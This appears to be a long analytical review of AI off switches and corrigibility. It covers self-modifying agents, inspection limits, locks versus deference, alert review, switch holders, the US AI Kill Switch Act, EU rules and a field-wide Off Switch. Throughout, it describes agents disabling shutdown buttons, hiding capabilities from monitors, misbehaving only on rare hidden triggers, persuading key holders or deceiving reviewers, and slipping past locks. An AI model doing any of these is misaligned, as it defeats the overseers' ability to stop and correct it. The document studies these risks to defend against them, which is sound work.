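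Wang and colleagues support the argument with a small experiment on a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, in which no agent modified itself. They trained one version up to a fixed limit and another well past it, then gave both the same corrections. Before the corrections, the two versions were 91.7% and 91.5% accurate. The corrections raised accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points in the version that stopped at the limit and by 0.44 in the other. The reported spreads around those gains, 0.39 and 0.33 points, were several times the difference between them, so this is weak evidence even about the classifier. They also cite better evidence from research on loss of plasticity, which shows that ordinary neural networks trained on one thing after another gradually become worse at learning. It is still conjecture that an agent would cause this loss in itself.

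The bookkeeper could still halt such an agent, so structural incorrigibility does not break the stop channel. But she could not take the milder option of correcting the agent and letting it carry on. She would have to replace it or tolerate its faults, and a firm that depends on the agent may tolerate a great deal.

Wang and colleagues accept that hard limits on actions are often the safest immediate defence. For the longer term, they propose that an agent's changes to itself take effect only if it can still learn from correction afterwards. One test would give the agent the same small batch of corrections before and after each change and compare how much it learned. They recognise that the agent must not be able to rewrite this check, and suggest outside approval or hardware protection. So although they object to relying on locks, their proposal adds another one, on the machinery of learning.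 If an agent's weights stay fixed while it works, a firm can more simply keep a clean copy that the agent cannot change.

### Why no inspector can clear every modified agent

If an agent has changed itself, or an attacker has changed it, the firm would like to know whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no inspection procedure can always answer this correctly. The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually finish or run forever.

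No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will finish or run forever. If a checker could do this for every program, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a checker that works in every case cannot exist.

Nayebi next turns any program P into an agent that outwardly does nothing while P runs and violates corrigibility once if P finishes. An inspector that could tell whether this agent ever misbehaves could also tell whether P ever finishes, which is impossible in general. For instance, if P searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, showing that the agent never misbehaves would prove Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that no such number exists. Nayebi extends the result to inspectors that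 use current proposals for AI-assisted oversight, such as a debate between two AI systems before a human judge.

The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every agent over unlimited time, but a particular agent may still be checkable. For example, an agent with no connection to the bank will never pay anyone directly, and an inspector can establish that without predicting its thoughts. Nayebi lists three responses: restrict the kinds of agent, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of detection and response. He doubts that people will accept the restriction. That may be true of the industry as a whole, but a firm can restrict its own accounts agent.

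The result is also less of a problem for locks than for inspection. Khan's gate only has to block a forbidden payment when the agent requests one, which does not require predicting whether the agent ever will. If anything, the impossibility of predicting every agent is a reason to have a gate.

With a time limit, the question is answerable in principle, because an inspector can follow every possible course of events up to the limit. That can still take a great deal of work, since ten possible inputs at each step give 10^20 cases after twenty steps. Nayebi states that a randomized procedure can do this check efficiently without revealing private data or the model's weights to the inspector. This claim needs qualifying, because Nayebi's definition of safe requires the chance of a violation to be exactly zero. An agent could pick a random hundred-digit number and misbehave only if that number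 solved a certain puzzle. Sampled runs would almost never reveal this, and no efficient general method is known for showing that such a puzzle has no solution. In practice, an efficient check can rule out reasonably common violations but not extremely rare ones.

Time-limited checks work well with expiring licenses. If the firm replaces the agent with a clean copy and clears its memory whenever a license runs out, the check has to cover only one license period. With one-month licenses, for example, an agent that would misbehave only in its second month would be replaced before then. The firm would also have to remove any notes or scheduled tasks the old copy had left elsewhere, since they could carry a change into the new one.

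### The comparability dilemma

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether people could give an AI system far more capable than any human institution a limited role in government, and later take the role away. Such a system would have to accept constraints that it could overcome, and there seem to be three ways for that to happen:

1. The system truly values accepting the constraints. But giving it that value is the alignment problem again.
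2. The constraints hold however capable the system is. Nobody has demonstrated any that would.
3. The system lacks the ability to overcome them. But the question assumed that it was capable enough.

Rost allows for a fourth, in which the system concludes that it should accept correction because it needs human trust to do its work, though Rost is unsure whether this differs from the first.

Rost compares the license to the Roman dictatorship, which gave one man full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that the arrangement worked because a dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and faced consequences if he refused. A large enough gap in capability would weaken all three conditions. The paper relies entirely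 on argument, and Rost thinks technical progress might still solve the problem of correction.

The third possibility is less contradictory than it looks, because an agent can surpass everyone at accounting, planning and programming and still lack the operator's signing key. A more capable agent can be unable to use a route that a signature requirement or a missing cable really closes. Rost could fairly answer that a sufficiently capable agent would get around the barrier, for example by persuading the person who holds the key. So a lock can block some routes, but the designers have to rely on the agent's restraint for the rest.

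Locks and dispositions can also strengthen each other. An ordinary agent gains by disabling its shutdown button whenever it expects to lose less by doing so than by being stopped. A lock would have to keep the loss from tampering larger than the loss from being stopped, even as the agent got better at breaking locks and its tasks became more valuable. A neutral agent of the kind Thornley proposes leaves the button alone as long as it would lose anything at all by tampering. The lock then only has to make that loss large enough to notice, which is far easier than making tampering impossible.

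Combining the two safeguards demands less of each but does not fully resolve the dilemma, because the firm still needs at least one of them to work. If training has failed to make the agent neutral, the lock again has to withstand everything the agent can do. If someone finds a way round the lock that requires no sacrifice from the agent, neutrality no longer gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

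### Do locks and deference fail together?

How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in the same situations as the first. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate this with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always coincide, all ten fail together 10% of the time, the same rate as a single technique.

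The same arithmetic applies to one lock and one deferential agent. If each fails 10% of the time independently, both fail 1% of the time. Suppose instead that half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both. The shared cause then occurs 5% of the time, and in the other 95% of cases each safeguard fails independently about 5.3% of the time. The chance that both fail is

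0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%,

or more than five times the independent figure. Making either safeguard more reliable in ordinary conditions would hardly help, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk.

Locks and deference can fail for clearly separate reasons. A programming error in the gate does not affect the agent's training, and an agent whose training went wrong does not gain a signing key as a result. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively found that many of their failure modes overlap. They left out controls on deployed systems, but considered such controls promising partly because they work so differently from these techniques. By this reasoning, adding a mediocre lock to a well-trained agent may improve safety more than adding another good training method.

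But two of the general failure modes they list could defeat both safeguards. One is a sudden jump in capability, which could put the agent in situations its training didn't cover and let it attack the lock in ways the lock wasn't built to stop. The other is an unwillingness to spend the money and time that safety requires. A firm in a hurry may skip the expensive training and also give the agent a second bank key because the gate is slow. The bookkeeper is a third shared weakness. If the agent can deceive her, she may approve its bad behaviour during training and later sign the instruction that opens the lock.

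Multiplying the two failure rates can also mislead when their causes are separate. A deferential agent does not try to break its lock, so a long record without a breach mostly shows how the lock performs when nothing is attacking it. The lock matters most when deference has failed and the agent may be searching for a way through. Its failure rate against such an agent is the one that counts, and it could be much higher than the everyday rate. The firm can reduce this risk by treating every blocked attempt to alter the stop channel as a sign that deference may have failed, and stopping the agent before it tries again.

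Researchers have not yet measured that failure rate well. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that permissions research assumes agents will follow correctly placed controls, while AI safety research studies agents that might comply only when watched. Researchers in neither field have specified which of the other field's guarantees they can rely on. The paper calls for tests of permission systems against agents that reason about how the controls work, and for safety tests in which agents hand tasks to one another. The most useful test for the bookkeeper would put a highly capable agent with a known reason to resist behind the lock she intends to use, and count how often it gets through before anyone stops it.

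## Who may press the switch, and will they?

Even with a perfect lock, the decision link depends on people, who have to judge the danger correctly and in time, and accept the consequences of stopping. The bookkeeper may misread the warning, or read it correctly but delay the shutdown because it is payday.

### Ten alerts a day

Suppose the company that supplies the accounts agent runs it for 1,000 customers, once a day each. The numbers in this example are invented. One run in 10,000 is dangerous. A detector raises an alert for 95% of dangerous runs and, by mistake, for 1% of harmless ones. An average day therefore brings

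0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 real alerts and 999.9 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false ones.

That makes about ten alerts a day, of which about one in 106 is real. Harmless runs are so much more common than dangerous ones that, even with a good detector, false alarms on 1% of them far outnumber the real alerts. Catching every dangerous run would raise the share of real alerts only to one in 101, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about one in 12.

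The company could stop every run that triggers an alert, or have a reviewer decide which ones to stop. It could also pause each run at a deadline unless a reviewer has cleared it, which is OpenAI's 30-minute rule with an automatic pause. Suppose reviewers reach 80% of alerts in time and, of those, recognise 90% of the real ones and wrongly stop 5% of the harmless runs.

| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped in a year, out of 36.5 | Harmless runs stopped in a year |
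|---|---|---|
| Stop at every alert | 35 | 3,650 |
| Stop only if a reviewer decides to | 25 | 146 |
| Pause unless a reviewer clears the alert | 32 | 876 |

The pause rule stops seven more dangerous runs than plain review does, because it stops a run when nobody has examined the alert. It also stops 730 more harmless runs, so it is worth having only if a dangerous run does more than about 105 times as much harm as a needless stop. Stopping at every alert is worth the further disruption only if that ratio is above about 1,000, because the extra runs it stops are ones that a reviewer has examined and cleared. Plain review may be enough where the risk is a duplicate invoice, but the automatic stop seems worth the disruption for an agent that might break into another company's computers.

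The table leaves out delay. An agent that can empty an account in five minutes will have finished long before a half-hour deadline. The company could instead pause the run at once and let the reviewer release it, which would mean ten short interruptions a day. This is probably the best choice for the accounts agent, because nearly all invoices can wait half an hour.

All of these rules except the automatic stop depend on the reviewers' attention, which is hard to measure. Someone who cleared every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. If reviewers recognised only half of the real alerts they examined, the pause rule would stop 21 dangerous runs a year instead of 32, and the company might see no change in its daily figures. It could test the reviewers by planting alerts whose answers it already knew. An attacker could also wear the reviewers down with false alarms. Ninety extra a day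 would reduce the share of real alerts to about one in 1,050.

### Who should hold the switch

Even an attentive reviewer may let a run continue when it should be stopped, because the reviewer works for a supplier that bears only part of the damage. Suppose that stopping a run costs the supplier $100 and that a dangerous run does $100,000 of damage, of which the supplier would have to pay a tenth. When an alert arrives, the expected damage is about $940, so the run should stop. But the supplier's own expected loss is only $94, so even a careful and honest supplier would save money by letting the run continue.

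This is the main weakness of leaving the switch with the developer. The developer is otherwise the obvious holder, because it understands the system best and can stop it for every customer at once. The customer has more reason to stop a bad payment, because the money is hers, and she knows which suppliers are genuine. But she can stop only her own agent, and if all 1,000 agents develop the same fault, each customer sees one odd payment and nobody sees the pattern. She may also hesitate if her firm depends on the agent.

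A government doesn't lose sales when a system stops, and it can act for people who are neither developers nor customers. It also knows less about the system, takes longer to decide, and could use the switch against a company or a user it dislikes. Sharing the switch can limit such misuse, but the rule for sharing it matters a great deal. Say the developer, a customers' representative and a government agency each hold a key. Each would order a stop in 80% of real emergencies, and each would give way to 5% of attempts to force a wrongful stop by threats, bribes or deception. If they act independently, the results are:

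| Who must agree to a stop | Chance of a stop in a real emergency | Chance that an attempt to force a wrongful stop succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder | 99% | 14% |
| Any two | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three holders to agree to a stop lets the most reluctant one block it. For most systems it would be better to let any one holder stop the system and require two to restart it. A wrongful stop would then last only until the other two agreed to end it, and nobody could restart a dangerous system by threatening one person. This rule works better for payroll than for a power grid, where even a short stop can do serious harm. It also needs holders with different interests, because if all three lose money whenever the system is off, they will tend to hesitate together, and the figures in the table will be too optimistic.

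An expiring license is safer against coercion than an off switch where the greater danger is that the system keeps running, and an off switch is safer where people can't do without the system. A criminal who wants to keep a dangerous system running only has to threaten the holder of an off switch into doing nothing, which leaves no trace. If the system runs on a license, he needs a new signature for each renewal, and each time the holder can refuse or send a code that secretly raises the alarm. A criminal who wants to force a wrongful stop has to make the holder of an off switch act, but he only has to keep the holder of a license from signing.

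The switch itself is also a valuable target for attackers. An intruder who stole the supplier's stop key could halt a thousand payrolls and demand money to restore them. A separate key for each customer would limit the damage but slow down a stop that had to reach everyone.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to maintain the switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026.

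The bill covers AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. The bookkeeper's firm would have no duties under the bill, though the company whose model her agent uses might.

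Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
2. conduct by the system that nobody intended and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
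3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
4. loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary would act through the Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance itself by audit or inspection, the same sensible precaution as Lu's separate verifier. However, the bill doesn't require the switch to be out of the AI system's reach. Interference with a shutdown would count as an incident, but by then the switch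 might already have failed.

An incident counts only if it happens outside red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its faults) and other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would therefore cover a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents reached another company's computers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it may not apply at all to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

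A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would close that gap. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Act would therefore cover unreleased models and allow an order before harm occurs.

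The Kill Switch Act's penalties are meant to overcome a company's reluctance to shut down its system. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and up to $2 million for other violations. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would far exceed what it earned by keeping the system running. But a system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than $20 million a day, so its company could profit by defying the order. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which would probably worry a company of that size more than the fine.

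In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, but the President could still veto it. His administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

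### The case against a government switch

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes objections from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to solve a cyber intrusion immediately with such a law, and far more likely to use it wrongly or create unforeseen problems. He also expects a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the legal minimum and no longer competing to do better. The article adds that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

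The last charge is weak because the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The news may well still have influenced when he introduced it. The bill could create a false baseline, but that worry is speculative, since a legal minimum doesn't stop a company from exceeding it.

Thierer is right about speed. An agent could finish whatever it was doing before officials had established that an incident occurred, consulted two other departments and sent an order. The power would be more useful against a company that knows its system is dangerous and keeps it running because stopping is expensive. In that case the government has days rather than minutes, and the threat of an order may be enough to make the company stop.

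Supporters can answer the fear of misuse by noting that the government would have little direct control. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would get no access to companies' servers. It would have to send an order to the company, and it could start with a limited measure such as disabling one capability. An intruder in the department's computers therefore could not shut down an AI system directly, but might try to forge an order. The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress.

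Even with these safeguards, the bill leaves more room for misuse than this answer suggests. Its definition of loss of control requires no minimum harm, so an official could treat almost any unintended behaviour as an incident. An order could suspend users whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or just the system's terms of service. An official could try to use that power against a critic, limited only by the requirement that orders be proportionate. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not reply within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for that court to act. Requiring a court hearing within days and narrowing the definition of loss of control would remove much of this danger without delaying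 the first order.

Rejecting the bill would not necessarily prevent government intervention. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*, the bill's sponsors say the Department of Commerce has already used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If so, officials will intervene anyway, using laws written for other purposes, which is a fair argument for a procedure that at least specifies what triggers an intervention and how to appeal it.

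### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, which is meant for the customer. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the button, and pressing it must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". The people who oversee the system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is relevant to anyone who reviews ten alerts a day, though a law can't ensure that reviewers stay attentive when they are tired.

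Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, except in some police, border, migration and asylum work. The rule rightly makes it harder to act on the system's output while leaving one person free to stop the system.

None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education or the courts, and from August 2, 2028 to those that are part of regulated products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities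 must comply by August 2, 2030.

Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that only pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the bookkeeper could not rely on Article 14 to get a stop button. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

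European regulators will be able to force some AI systems off the market, but this power is not an emergency stop. The EU's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and its powers include withdrawing them from the market. When a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### An off switch for the whole field

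An order to one company does not stop its competitors. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI want governments to be able to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They call the technology, laws and institutions needed for this an Off Switch. They distinguish it from a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers have good reason to think it safe to resume. They believe a Halt will eventually be needed to prevent human extinction. They acknowledge that others may disagree, but argue that humanity should at least be able to stop if it decides to.

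This argument for being prepared is persuasive, but it leaves out the danger that the ability to stop poses before anyone uses it. An institution that can stop AI work everywhere can also decide who may continue. Barnett and Scher recognise this danger. Their ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, put the risk of a harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship, at medium under their plan, and the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of war at low. They rate the lock-in risk as high for a US government project to dominate AI, and as medium if development is left mainly to companies.

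The plan relies heavily on control of computing power, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which governments might be able to track. Much of the design is still missing. Barnett and Scher ask which features an effective Off Switch needs, how to persuade different countries to build it, and how governments could check that known chips aren't being used to break a Halt. They also ask how companies and governments should respond to an emergency, and what could restrain AI development besides chip controls and security.

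They also ask how far a Halt has to be international, and how soon. A single country could build an Off Switch for its own companies without waiting for a treaty. But pressing it would give the country's rivals the lead, so its government might be as reluctant as any company. An international switch would reduce that reluctance if every country had to stop together, but each would need convincing evidence that the others had stopped.

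The spread of model weights would defeat either version for the models concerned. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, whatever happens to the original developer. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors who look for giant data centres could miss it. If 100 organisations had copies and each was 99% likely to obey a Halt, the chance that all of them would obey is

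0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the same limit, because its definition of a covered company excludes an organisation that downloads a model and runs it privately. Barnett and Scher expect that, on the present course, developers will probably release highly capable models openly, after which nobody can recall the copies. An Off Switch could still keep anyone from training a stronger model, but to stop the copies already in circulation, governments would have to control the chips that run them. Chips already sold lack the kind of off-switch Petrie proposes, so the weights have to be protected before an emergency.
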